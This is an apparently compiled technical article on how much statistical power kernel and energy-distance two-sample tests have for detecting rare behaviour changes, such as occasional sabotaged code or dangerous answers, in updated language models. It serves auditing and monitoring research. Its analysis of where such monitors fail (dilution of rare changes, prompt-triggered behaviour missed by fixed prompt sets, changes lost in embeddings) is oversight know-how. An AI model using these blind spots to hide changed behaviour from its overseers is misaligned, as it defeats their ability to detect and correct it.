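# Statistical power of high-dimensional two-sample tests for rare behaviour shifts in AI models

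## What a two-sample test of a model's behaviour is

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. Biologists use such tests to check whether they can combine measurements from two laboratories in one analysis. AI developers and auditors use them on the outputs of language models, for example to check whether an updated model still behaves like the one it replaces. They don't have to list in advance which behaviours might have changed, but the tests are less good at detecting rare changes.

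Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers from an old model and 10,000 from a new one. The old model never gives dangerous instructions, and the new one does so once in 1,000 answers. The new sample then contains about ten dangerous answers, and the chance that it contains none is roughly 1 in 22,000 (own calculation, assuming independent answers). But the developer doesn't know what to look for, and has to distinguish those ten answers from the ordinary variation among the other 19,990.

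### Null hypothesis, false positives and power

The old model's outputs follow a distribution P, and the new model's follow a distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. A test computes one number from the two samples, the test statistic, and reports a difference when that number exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate α is the probability that the test reports a difference when P = Q, and the tester fixes it in advance (5% in the examples here). Power is the probability that the test reports a difference when P and Q differ in a given way.

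A test's power depends on P, Q and the sample size, which is the number of outputs from each model. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) describes how to measure power by drawing samples of the chosen size from a P and a Q that differ, running the test, repeating this many times, and taking the share of runs in which the test detects a difference.

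For language models, the hypothesis must also specify the distribution of prompts. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), an auditor draws prompts from a chosen distribution π and collects answers from both models. The null hypothesis is that prompt-answer pairs have the same distribution under both models. It does not cover prompts outside π.

A non-significant result does not show that the models are equal. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives a construction that illustrates why. Adapted to the developer's case, it starts with a recording of 100 million answers from the old model and a second model that replies with random picks from that recording. More than 60% of the time, 10,000 draws from the second model contain no repeated pick. In those cases, the draws have exactly the same distribution as 10,000 fresh draws from the old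 model, so no statistic can separate the two. Any guarantee of power at a fixed sample size therefore needs an assumption about how P and Q differ.

### The permutation test

The threshold usually comes from a permutation test. If the two models behave identically, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should make no systematic difference. In the version that Reddi and colleagues set out, the developer would proceed as follows:

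1. Compute the test statistic T on the real samples.
2. Pool all 20,000 answers, shuffle them, call the first 10,000 "old" and the rest "new", and compute T again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times. The values show how large T gets by chance alone.
4. Find the level that only 5% of the shuffled values exceed, and report a difference if the real T lies above it.

Equivalently, the tester can compute a p-value, the share of shuffles in which T is at least as large as in the unshuffled data, and compare it with 5%. The code in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) does this with 500 shuffles by default.

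If the developer did know what to look for, T could be the number of dangerous answers in the new sample minus the number in the old. Before shuffling, T is 10 − 0 = 10. In a shuffle, each of the ten answers lands in the "new" pile about half the time, so all ten land there in about one shuffle in 1,000 (own calculation). The p-value is therefore about 0.001, and the test easily detects a difference. Shuffling works with rare events, and whether the test detects them depends on the choice of T.

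### From text to vectors

Counting dangerous answers requires a judge, which is a classifier, usually a language model, that labels whether an output shows a behaviour. General two-sample tests don't need a judge because they compare the outputs themselves, but raw text is hard to compare. Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (word pieces), as Gao and colleagues note, and a long answer may be 250 tokens long. The number of possible answers of that length has nearly 1,300 digits (own calculation), so two samples may have no answers in common.

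Testers convert each output into a representation, a vector of d numbers. They usually do this with a text-embedding model, a neural network that maps texts of similar meaning to nearby vectors, and d is then typically in the hundreds or thousands. The numbers can also be behaviour scores, such as the answer's length or whether it contains a refusal. *AgentProv* (2026), a method for auditing companies that sell access to AI agents, sorts each answer into one of a few options per prompt template, and the representation records which option.

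The embedding step limits what the test can detect. If the embedding model maps sabotaged code to the same point as the sound version, no statistic can recover the difference. Making d very large to guard against this increases the number of samples the test needs.

### Mean embeddings, MMD and energy distance

The simplest statistic is the distance between the average of the old vectors and the average of the new ones. Each average is a mean embedding in the plain sense of the term. Two distributions can have the same average but differ in every other respect, and this statistic cannot detect those differences.

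One remedy is to compute further features of each output first (squares and products of the d numbers, say) and average those as well. A kernel does this without anyone writing the features out. It is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two outputs are, and every valid kernel equals the inner product of two feature vectors φ(x) and φ(y), which may be infinitely long. The mean embedding in the kernel sense is the average of φ(x) over a distribution, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the mean embeddings of P and Q. Gretton and colleagues show that the squared MMD needs only the kernel:

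MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here E stands for an average, x and x′ are independent outputs from P, and y and y′ are independent outputs from Q. The formula adds the average similarity between two old outputs to the average similarity between two new outputs, then subtracts twice the average similarity between an old output and a new one. If P = Q, the terms cancel. The "maximum" in the name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest gap between the two models' average scores under any scoring function of bounded size in the kernel's family of functions.

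A toy case shows how much hangs on the kernel. Let d = 1, let the old model's outputs sit at 1 and 3, and the new model's at 0 and 4. Both averages are 2. One kernel multiplies the two numbers; the other takes the smaller of the two. With the second kernel, the four pairs within the old sample (1 with 1, 1 with 3, 3 with 1, 3 with 3) score 1, 1, 1 and 3, which averages to 1.5. The rest follows in the same way (own calculation):

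| Kernel | Within old | Within new | Across | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two numbers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 + 4 − 8 = 0 |
| Smaller of the two numbers | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5 |

With the product kernel, the only feature is the number itself, so the MMD compares averages and detects no difference. With the second kernel, it detects that the new outputs are more spread out.

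A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when P = Q. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), is characteristic; γ sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. *Laplacian U-Processes for Multiple Change-Point Detection in Dependent Text Networks* (2026), which applies such methods to historical Chinese articles, notes that an MMD with a characteristic kernel can detect any fixed change that the text's representation preserves. The test cannot detect changes that the representation discards, and it may miss others at a realistic sample size. A kernel that scores 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise can detect every difference given enough samples, but Gao and colleagues warn that it may have low power in small samples, where no answer occurs twice. They prefer to count the positions at which two answers have the same token, although that kernel cannot detect some differences.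 Exact matching makes more sense in *AgentProv*, where there are only a few options. The mean embedding is then the list of option frequencies, and the squared MMD is the squared distance between two such lists.

Energy distance does the same job with distances in place of similarities:

D(P, Q) = 2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖

On the toy points, the energy distance is 2 × 2 − 1 − 2 = 1, twice the squared MMD of 0.5 in the table. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, prove that energy distance always equals twice the squared MMD for a matching kernel. For non-negative numbers, the "smaller of the two" kernel matches ordinary distance. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) also treats the two as one family whose members differ only in the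 choice of distance. Theoretical results for one therefore largely carry over to the other.

A permutation test shows whether an energy distance of 1 is large for these points. The points 0, 1, 3 and 4 can be split into two labelled pairs in six ways. The two splits that separate 0 and 1 from 3 and 4 give an energy distance of 5, and the other four give 1. Every split gives a distance at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 1 and the test provides no evidence of a difference. Even the most extreme split would have a p-value of 2/6, so this test on four points can never detect a difference at the 5% level (own calculation). The observed distance is positive because the estimate counts each output as perfectly similar to itself. The unbiased estimate of Gretton and colleagues leaves out these self-comparisons and can be negative; on the toy points with the second kernel it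 is −1.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a working monitor for model services that combines these parts. The monitor sends a fixed set of prompts, collects several answers of a few tokens to each, and embeds the answers as vectors. It computes the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results. The permutation test shuffles answers only within each prompt, so it always compares answers to the same question. Each "fingerprint" takes 800 requests.

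### A model of a rare shift

Since power needs an assumption about how P and Q differ, the theory of rare changes needs one too. The usual choice is a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

R is the distribution of outputs under the changed behaviour, and ε, the affected fraction, is the share of the new model's outputs that come from it. It is as if the new model answered exactly as the old model would with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise drew its answer from R. In the developer's case ε is 0.001. Much smaller values still matter at scale. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that if the probability of a harmful output is one in a million, a model answering a million queries a day will produce one harmful output a day on average.

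If a fraction ε of a model's outputs has changed, a sample of n outputs contains about nε changed ones. If ε is 0.001 on the monitor's prompts, an 800-request fingerprint contains 0.8 changed answers on average, and about 45% of fingerprints contain none (own calculation, assuming independent answers). Even when a fingerprint contains some, a statistic built on averages dilutes their effect.

The mixture is also a generous assumption because it holds everything except R fixed, so a detection can only come from the behaviour of interest. Real updates tend to shift tone, length and formatting throughout the model's outputs, which makes P ≠ Q for harmless reasons. A sensitive test will correctly detect that difference, but the developer will learn nothing about R.

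### Two ways of being rare

An affected fraction ε of one in 1,000 can describe quite different models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. If the old model never shows the behaviour, ε is the new model's average elicitation probability over the prompts in use. This average is 0.001 whether one prompt in 1,000 triggers the behaviour every time and the others never do, or every prompt triggers it once in 1,000 answers. ε is therefore defined only for a given set of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) accordingly defines a rare behaviour in terms of the model, the metric and the prompt distribution together.

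(For the triggered kind the mixture formula is slightly off. The changed answers displace the old answers to the trigger prompts, rather than a uniform slice of P. The size of the shift is still ε.)

It is easy to find behaviours that are rare among a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so yields one fixed answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

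A judge labelled all those answers, and its errors could inflate these rates. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a hit on about 63% of requests through such errors alone (own calculation). But if the judge errs about equally often on every model, such errors can explain at most Olmo's 17.9%, so most of Llama's 74.0% is real.

Suppose the developer now spends the 10,000 answers on a fixed set of 100 prompts, with 100 answers to each. If the behaviour appears once in 1,000 answers to any prompt, the developer should see about ten dangerous answers, and more with further sampling. If instead one prompt in 1,000 triggers it, the chance that the set contains no trigger is about 90% (own calculation, assuming that the developer drew the 100 prompts at random from those that users send). If the set contains no trigger, the two models are identical on those prompts,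 however many answers the developer samples. The null hypothesis is then true for that set, and a correct test reports a difference only at its false positive rate. Rerunning the same set after the next update would miss the same triggers. A fixed prompt set can therefore miss prompt-triggered behaviour altogether. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

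Using the same budget to sample one answer to each of 10,000 different prompts removes the asymmetry. The sample then contains about ten dangerous answers in either case, but with only one answer per prompt, we cannot tell whether the prompt was a trigger or the dangerous answer came up by chance.

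## Theory: how the required sample grows with the dimension of the representation

A change in behaviour may shift only a few of the d numbers in a representation, but all d vary from one answer to the next. If the developer doesn't know which few shift, the test must include the noise from all of them. How fast the required sample grows with d depends on what the developer assumes. If the developer assumes that the change shifts the average vector, the required sample grows with √d. If the developer assumes only that the two distributions are smooth, it grows roughly exponentially in d, and past a few dozen dimensions no realistic sample is large enough.

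### The noise in a squared distance

We use the squared distance between the two sample means. The difference between the true means is δ. We assume that both models have the same covariance matrix Σ, the d × d table of how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, so tr Σ is the total variance.

Each sample mean differs from its true mean by a random error with covariance Σ/n, so the difference between the two sample means is δ plus an error with covariance 2Σ/n. Even if δ = 0, the squared length of that error averages 2 tr Σ/n. The unbiased estimate removes this average by leaving out self-comparisons, but the fluctuation around it remains. For normally distributed errors, the variance of the squared length is twice the trace of the error's squared covariance matrix, or 8 tr Σ²/n². The noise under the null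 therefore has a standard deviation of about √(8 tr Σ²)/n. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) uses the same null variance for a broader class of distributions.

With many dimensions the noise is close to normal, so the 5% threshold lies 1.645 standard deviations above zero. For 80% power, ‖δ‖² has to lie another 0.842 standard deviations above the threshold:

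‖δ‖² = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(8 tr Σ²)/n

If the d coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, then tr Σ² = d, and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7√d / ‖δ‖²

For ‖δ‖ = 0.1 and d = 1,024, this is about 22,500 outputs from each model (own calculation). At that sample size, noise adds about 0.091 to the squared distance, nine times the true value of 0.01. The test works only because the added amount varies little between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

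Now suppose the developer knows the direction in which the mean would move. Projecting every vector onto that direction leaves one number per output, and a one-sided comparison of two averages needs n = 2 × 2.487²/‖δ‖², or about 1,240 (own calculation). Not knowing the direction makes the required n 18 times larger. In both cases, halving ‖δ‖ quadruples n, which matters here because a rare shift moves the mean only in proportion to ε.

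The short formula drops a second noise term, 8δᵀΣδ/n, which appears only when the models differ. With the full power formula of Ramdas and colleagues, 22,500 outputs give 78% power, and reaching 80% requires about 23,300 (own calculation). The short formula therefore underestimates the required sample. The omission matters more in low dimensions, and below about d = 50 the dropped term is the larger of the two noise terms.

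In general, a better statistic cannot avoid the √d. Ramdas and colleagues prove that when the outputs are normal with Σ = σ²I (equal variances and no correlation), no test with the same false positive rate has higher power against the least favourable direction, and the match holds down to the constants. Hotelling's classical test rescales the data by the inverse of Σ, so it must estimate Σ, which has 524,800 distinct entries at d = 1,024. As d approaches n, the test's power falls to the false positive rate. Doing better requires information about the direction of the shift. A judge supplies this by reducing each output to one number, but a test along one direction has no power against a shift at right angles to it.

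### Estimating the MMD is not the same as testing it

The MMD test loses power as the dimension d grows, because the squared MMD it has to detect gets smaller. Some people had inferred that the test works equally well in any dimension because, for a bounded kernel, the error in estimating the squared MMD shrinks like 1/√n whatever the dimension. Reddi and colleagues trace this mistake to a familiar problem where the same inference would be sound. Estimating the mean of a Gaussian is harder than deciding whether the mean is zero, so anyone who can do the first can do the second, but with the MMD, testing is harder than estimation.

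By their formula, the squared MMD between two unit-variance Gaussians in d dimensions whose means differ by δ is about ‖δ‖²/(e(d + 2)), where e ≈ 2.718, for a Gaussian kernel with the usual bandwidth. If ‖δ‖ = 1, this is about 0.03 at d = 10 and 0.0004 at d = 1,000 (own calculation). An estimation error of 0.001 is therefore negligible at d = 10 but larger than the squared MMD itself at d = 1,000.

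The shrinking signal is only part of the explanation, because the noise shrinks too. In the expansion by Ramdas and colleagues, the sample MMD behaves like the squared distance between sample means divided by the squared bandwidth, γ². If γ² grows in proportion to d, the signal falls like 1/d and the noise under the null falls like 1/√d, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls like 1/√d (own calculation), the same penalty as before.

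### What counts as a fair comparison across dimensions

Whether power falls with dimension in a simulation depends on how the simulated difference changes with d. If the old distribution is centred at the origin and the new one has mean 1 when d = 1, the new mean in higher dimensions could be (1, 0, …, 0) or (1, 1, …, 1). Reddi and colleagues found that Gretton and colleagues had used (1, 1, …, 1) in their main paper, where power hardly fell, and that a companion paper on choosing kernels had used (1, 0, …, 0), where power fell fast. Neither paper justified its choice.

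They propose holding the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence constant. This measures how much evidence an output from one distribution gives, on average, for that distribution over the other, and it governs how hard the two are to tell apart with any method. For Gaussians with unit variances and mean difference δ, it equals ‖δ‖²/2. Setting δ = (1, 0, …, 0) keeps the divergence at 1/2 in every dimension, so this alternative is fair in this sense. With δ = (1, 1, …, 1), it rises to d/2, so the problem gets easier as d grows.

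Reddi and colleagues then simulated fair alternatives:

- Gaussians with separated means, tested with a Gaussian kernel at bandwidths from 1 up to d, lost power as d grew at every bandwidth.
- Laplace distributions (which have heavier tails) with separated means, tested with a Laplace kernel at bandwidths up to d², did the same.
- So did Gaussians that had the same mean but differed in the variance of one coordinate, 4 against 1.

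Fair alternatives keep the KL divergence constant as the dimension grows. This is the right benchmark when the extra dimensions carry no information about the behaviour change, but it is too pessimistic when they do. Suppose a developer replaces an embedding of 384 numbers with one of 1,024. If the added numbers don't respond to the changed behaviour, the divergence stays the same and the larger embedding only adds noise. If they separate sabotaged code from sound code that the smaller embedding put at the same point, the divergence rises and the switch may increase power. By the formula above, ‖δ‖² has to rise by about 63% for the larger embedding to match the smaller one's power (own calculation, with unit variances in both embeddings).

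### The choice of bandwidth

Most testers set the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth γ by the median heuristic, which uses the median distance between pairs of outputs. This choice makes sense in high dimensions. With 1,024 uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance, nearly every pair of outputs has a squared distance of about 2,048. At the median bandwidth, a typical pair has a kernel value of exp(−1), or 0.37. At γ = 10 the value is about one billionth, so all outputs look equally dissimilar (own calculation). Reddi and colleagues show that the MMD between the Gaussian distributions they study vanishes exponentially fast in d when the bandwidth is too small, but only polynomially when it is too large.

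In their Gaussian simulations, the median heuristic gave the highest power of all the bandwidths tried. It did badly for the Laplace distributions, where γ = d or even d² worked better. This may be partly because the Laplace kernel in their proof sums absolute differences between coordinates, which grows like d, whereas their median heuristic uses Euclidean distance, which grows like √d. Taking the median of the kernel's distances would have given a bandwidth of order d, which their analysis finds best (own inference). The heuristic should at least use the same distance as the kernel.

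Ramdas and colleagues support this further by proving that, once γ² is well above 2 tr Σ, the power of the Gaussian-kernel MMD against a mean shift does not depend on γ and equals that of a test that compares only means. Energy distance has the same power. The median heuristic chooses a γ² of roughly 2 tr Σ, which is on the borderline and not covered by the proof, but their simulations do cover it. They drew d outputs from each distribution, with d from 40 to 200 and a mean shift of length 1 in the Gaussian case. The kernel, energy and mean tests had practically the same power for Gaussian, Laplace, beta and mixture distributions. The formula puts that power at about 66% for d = 40 and 99% for d = 200 (own calculation).

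The two papers do not conflict, although one reports decaying power and the other a "free lunch". As d grows, every test loses power against a mean shift of unknown direction, and the kernel tests lose no more than the specialised ones. When only the covariances differ, the kernel tests can detect the change but the mean test cannot. The choice of bandwidth then matters again.

The MMD has this advantage only if it compares every pair of outputs, which means about a billion pairs with 22,500 outputs from each model. Faster versions use each output in only one comparison, but Ramdas and colleagues show that for weak signals this raises the required sample size by far more than a constant factor. In the worked example, the faster version would need about 500 million outputs per model instead of 22,500 (own calculation). A better way to save computing is to set the threshold without shuffling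 the outputs. Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025), in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, average the pairwise scores differently so that the threshold comes from the normal distribution. They report only a minor loss of power.

### Which differences remain visible

A model's behaviour can change without changing the average. Suppose one coordinate records whether a request was dangerous and another records whether the model refused it. If the new model refuses as often as the old one but refuses requests at random, both averages stay the same and only the covariance between the coordinates changes.

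Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, work out when kernel tests and energy distance can detect such differences. They again start from the fact that nearly all pairs of points in high dimensions are about equally far apart. Because distances deviate only slightly from a common value, one can expand the kernel in powers of those deviations. The first-order terms reflect the means and the total variance. Covariances enter at the second order, and third and higher moments (averages of products of three or more coordinates) enter at later orders, with smaller weight each time.

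What the test can detect therefore depends on how fast the total number of outputs N grows compared with d:

| Growth of N | Differences that the test can detect | Boundary at d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than √d | Means and total variance | 32 |
| Slower than d^(3/2) | Means and covariances | about 33,000 |
| Slower than d^(7/2) | The first four moments | about 34 billion |

We calculated the last column ourselves, and it gives only orders of magnitude because the theory covers growth rates but doesn't specify the constants. A sample size within one of these ranges also doesn't guarantee detection. For example, when the sample size is between √d and d, the test detects a change in covariances only if the sum of the squared differences between all entries of the two covariance matrices is large enough. A change in a single entry, as in the refusal example, may well be too small.

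A test with the Gaussian kernel can in principle detect any difference, but at d = 1,024 and a few tens of thousands of outputs it is close to a comparison of means and covariances. However, Yan and Zhang assume that no direction has a very large variance and that the total variance grows in proportion to d, which excludes representations whose variance is concentrated in a few directions.

### When the developer assumes only smoothness

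All of the sample sizes so far apply to a particular kind of difference. A more cautious developer might want a test that detects every difference of a given size, assuming only that the densities of P and Q are smooth. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, derive the sample size such a test needs by extending a one-dimensional proof by Yuri Ingster.

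They let the densities live on the unit cube in d dimensions and measure the difference by the L² distance Δ, the square root of the integral of (p − q)². Smoothness has an order s. At s = 1, the density can change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, and larger s puts similar limits on its derivatives. The smallest difference that a test can reliably detect is then of order

Δ ≈ n^(−2s/(4s + d))

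The lower bound is stated first for a simpler problem, in which the tester compares one sample with a known uniform distribution. If Δ is below a constant times this rate, every test has a false positive rate and a worst-case miss rate that add up to at least 1/2. A test with a 5% false positive rate therefore has at most 55% power against some difference of that size. The two-sample problem has the same rate.

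The constants are unknown, so the formula gives no sample size directly. It does give the factor by which n must grow to halve the detectable difference, which is 2^(2 + d/(2s)) (own calculation):

| Dimension | Smoothness s = 1 | Smoothness s = 2 | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 128 | 23 | 4 |
| 100 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 134 million | 4 |

A chi-squared test, which divides the cube into cells and compares counts, attains the rate if the cells are the right size. Arias-Castro and colleagues set the number of divisions per axis to n^(2/(4s + d)), rounded down. With 10,000 outputs and s = 2, that gives two divisions per axis at d = 10, or 1,024 cells. At d = 100 it gives one, so the whole cube is a single cell and the test cannot detect any difference. Two divisions per axis at d = 100 would require about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ outputs (own calculation).

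The same paper illustrates why this happens with the inner cube that runs from 1/4 to 3/4 along every axis. If outputs are uniform, a sample of 10,000 puts about ten of them in that cube at d = 10. At d = 100 the expected number is about 10⁻²⁶ (own calculation), so a sample of that size would almost certainly not distinguish two distributions that differ only inside the cube. The illustration is a little unfair, because a developer would not be troubled by a difference confined to a region that no output ever reaches. But the theorem also covers differences made of many small bumps and dips spread across the whole unit cube.

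Other tests attain the same rate but do not improve on it. *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (2020) shows that a permutation test attains it, so permutation is not the reason the required sample grows with d. Kernels are not the reason either, since *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) attains the rate with a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth shrinks as n grows, at a speed that depends on the smoothness. Testers rarely know the smoothness, so *On the Optimality of Gaussian Kernel Based Nonparametric Tests against Smooth Alternatives* (2019) takes the largest standardised MMD over a range of bandwidths, which barely worsens the rate. According to *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026), a fixed bandwidth is enough for the Laplace kernel if the tester also reweights the kernel's features by how much they vary. In the simulations of *Boosting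 the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), tests that combined several kernels still lost power as d rose, but more slowly.

The rate that applies to an altered language model depends on whether the test must detect one particular change or every possible change. The rare-shift mixture adds ε(R − P) to the old distribution P, and for any fixed R the detectable ε falls like 1/√n, without d in the exponent. Arias-Castro and colleagues object to analyses of this kind. They see no good reason to hold the direction of the change fixed while the sample grows, and they note that doing so hides the curse of dimensionality in the constants. The new model does have one particular R, which doesn't get harder to detect as the sample grows. But the developer doesn't know R, and a guarantee to detect every possible R at a given sample size is subject to the slower rate, which has d in the exponent.

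### Effective dimension

The usual reply is that real embeddings don't use all of their dimensions. If most of the 1,024 numbers move together, d overstates the problem. The effective dimension, also called the participation ratio, makes this precise:

d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr Σ²

d_eff equals the number of directions with nonzero variance if their variances are equal, and is close to 1 if one direction dominates. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a soft version of the rank, which counts every direction with any variance. The paper also gives a kernel version, the square of the average of k(x, x) divided by the average of k(x, y)² for independent outputs x and y, so kernels on raw text have an effective dimension too.

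Centring the vectors first is important. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which uses the participation ratio to study how alike language models' answers are, subtracts the mean embedding because the mean direction otherwise dominates. Without centring, embeddings of quite varied texts could appear nearly one-dimensional.

Measured values on text can be strikingly low. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, report these for three widely used embedding models:

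| Embedding model | d | d_eff |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6-v2 | 384 | 15.7 |
| BGE-base | 768 | 16.6 |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 16.3 |

I would not build a budget on these figures alone.

These figures come from one preprint, most of whose authors work at a start-up. Barman and colleagues find that 17 or 18 directions hold 95% of the variance. Together with a d_eff of 16, that means about 17 directions of nearly equal variance and then a sudden drop, which is odd because one would expect the variance of varied text to tail off gradually. The effective dimension also depends as much on the texts as on the embedding model, so a developer should measure it on the old model's own answers.

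Even if the figures are right, a d_eff of 16 does not by itself reduce the required sample. The noise depends on tr Σ², which equals (tr Σ)²/d_eff. For a given total variance and a given ‖δ‖, a lower effective dimension means more noise, because fewer directions average it out. Replacing 1,024 with 16 in the formula would cut the sample by a factor of eight, but that calculation leaves out this effect. A lower effective dimension helps only if the change is large compared with the variation in the dominant directions.

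A made-up embedding with about the shape that Barman and colleagues report shows the difference. Let 16 loud directions have variance 1 and the other 1,008 quiet ones variance 0.001, which gives a d_eff of about 18. The mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation along one direction. The table gives the outputs needed from each model for 80% power (own calculation, assuming normal outputs):

| Direction of the shift | Plain squared distance | All directions rescaled to variance 1 | Direction known |
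|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | about 3,900 | about 22,500 | about 1,240 |
| Quiet | about 3 million | about 22,500 | about 1,240 |

In the favourable case, low effective dimension cuts the required sample to about a sixth of the 22,500. The short formula gives an eighth, which is too optimistic in so few dimensions. In the unfavourable case, low effective dimension increases the required sample more than a hundredfold, because the shift is small in absolute terms and noise in the high-variance directions hides it. Rescaling removes this risk but restores the full factor of √1,024. It also requires a good estimate of Σ, and so many more outputs than dimensions.

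High-variance directions in an embedding tend to reflect the main differences between answers, such as topic and language. Subtle sabotage of code may barely shift the embedding along these directions. The developer can measure tr Σ² in advance from the old model's answers, but not the direction of δ.

The slow rate for smooth densities also improves if the outputs lie on or near a surface of low dimension. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the rate for a tuned chi-squared test then depends only on the dimension of the surface. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (Cheng and Xie, 2021) proves a similar result for a kernel test whose bandwidth is matched to that dimension, and the result holds under some high-dimensional noise around the surface. With 16 dimensions and s = 2, halving the detectable difference takes 64 times as many outputs (own calculation), which is a large increase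 but no longer an absurd one. However, a participation ratio of 16 does not establish that the outputs lie on such a surface, because it measures how variance spreads over straight directions. In the made-up embedding above, the 1,008 low-variance directions still count in full towards the dimension of the surface.

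## Theory: why a test on average embeddings misses rare changes

Every sample size in the last section depends on ‖δ‖, the distance between the two models' mean vectors. If one answer in 1,000 changes, that distance is small however different the changed answers are, because the new model's mean averages each changed answer with 999 unchanged ones.

### Dilution

Under the mixture Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, the mean embedding of Q is the same mixture of the mean embeddings of P and R. Writing μ for a mean embedding,

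μ_Q − μ_P = (1 − ε)μ_P + εμ_R − μ_P = ε(μ_R − μ_P), so MMD²(P, Q) = ε² MMD²(P, R)

This holds for every kernel and for the plain average of the vectors. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) uses the same property to estimate what share of a mixed sample comes from an unknown source.

At ε = 0.001, the squared MMD between the two models is a millionth of the squared MMD between ordinary and changed answers. The noise does not shrink with ε, because nearly all of it comes from ordinary answers. It falls only as 1/n, so the required sample grows as 1/ε², and a change that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many outputs.

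Combining several kernels doesn't improve this rate. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* lets ε shrink as h/√N, where N is the total number of outputs, and shows that the power of a test with a fixed set of kernels then approaches a level that depends on h. *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (Cheng, Cloninger and Coifman, 2017) proves that its kernel test works if √n times the difference between the densities grows without limit, which under the mixture again means that n must grow faster than 1/ε². According to *Low-Rank Thinning* (2025), standard MMD tests can detect an MMD of order 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample, and this is the best possible rate for MMD tests. A large archive of old answers therefore can't make up for a small new sample, and at best it halves the number of new answers that a comparison of means needs (own calculation).

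Dilution occurs even in one dimension. *Multi-resolution two-sample comparison through the divide-merge Markov tree* (2014) compares several tests on one-dimensional data. The Cramér test, a form of energy distance, did well when the two distributions differed on a large scale and extremely poorly when they differed only in a small region.

The MMD depends only on the product of ε and the distance between P and R, so a change in one answer in 1,000 has the same effect on it as a change a tenth as large in one answer in 100. The developer can't tell from a significant result which of these has happened. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that nobody can determine ε, the share of changed answers, even from unlimited data, without a further assumption, such as that R does not contain a portion of P.

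### Changes that no sample size reveals

More samples overcome dilution, but they don't help a comparison of mean vectors if the changed answers don't move the average. This can happen when half of the changed answers are much longer than usual and half are much shorter.

A Gaussian kernel can detect this kind of change in principle, but sometimes with little power. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) ran an MMD test 1,000 times in each of several simulated settings. The test detected a shift in the mean in 91.2% of runs, but a change in the variance alone in only 7.1%, close to the 5% expected by chance. It usually missed the variance change because the MMD adds two differences that largely cancel. If the new outputs are more spread out, similarity within the old sample is higher than similarity across the samples, but similarity within the new sample is lower.

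A larger sample also can't recover a change that the embedding discards, and embeddings come close to discarding negation. Suppose the new model tells one user in 1,000 that two medicines are safe to combine, when the old model would have said they are not. The two answers get similar vectors because, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains, embedding models learn what words mean from the surrounding words, which are the same in both answers. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), one embedding model gives a sentence a cosine similarity of 0.94 with its negation, but only 0.82 with a sentence that should be much closer in meaning.

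However, the vectors still differ. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.94 corresponds to a distance of about 0.35 (own calculation). *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a similar number for text embeddings in a vision-language model, where adding "not" to a concept moved its vector by 31% of the vector's length, and in broadly the same direction for different concepts. The distance is short and a negation's rarity dilutes it further in the average, but enough samples would reveal the change. I expect one "not" to move the vector of a long answer much less than that of a two-word phrase.

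### A floor for every test

No test can detect a change that is absent from its sample. The probability that n new outputs include no changed one is (1 − ε)ⁿ. In that case the new sample is just n draws from P, and the test reports a difference no more often than its false positive rate. Therefore

power ≤ α + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

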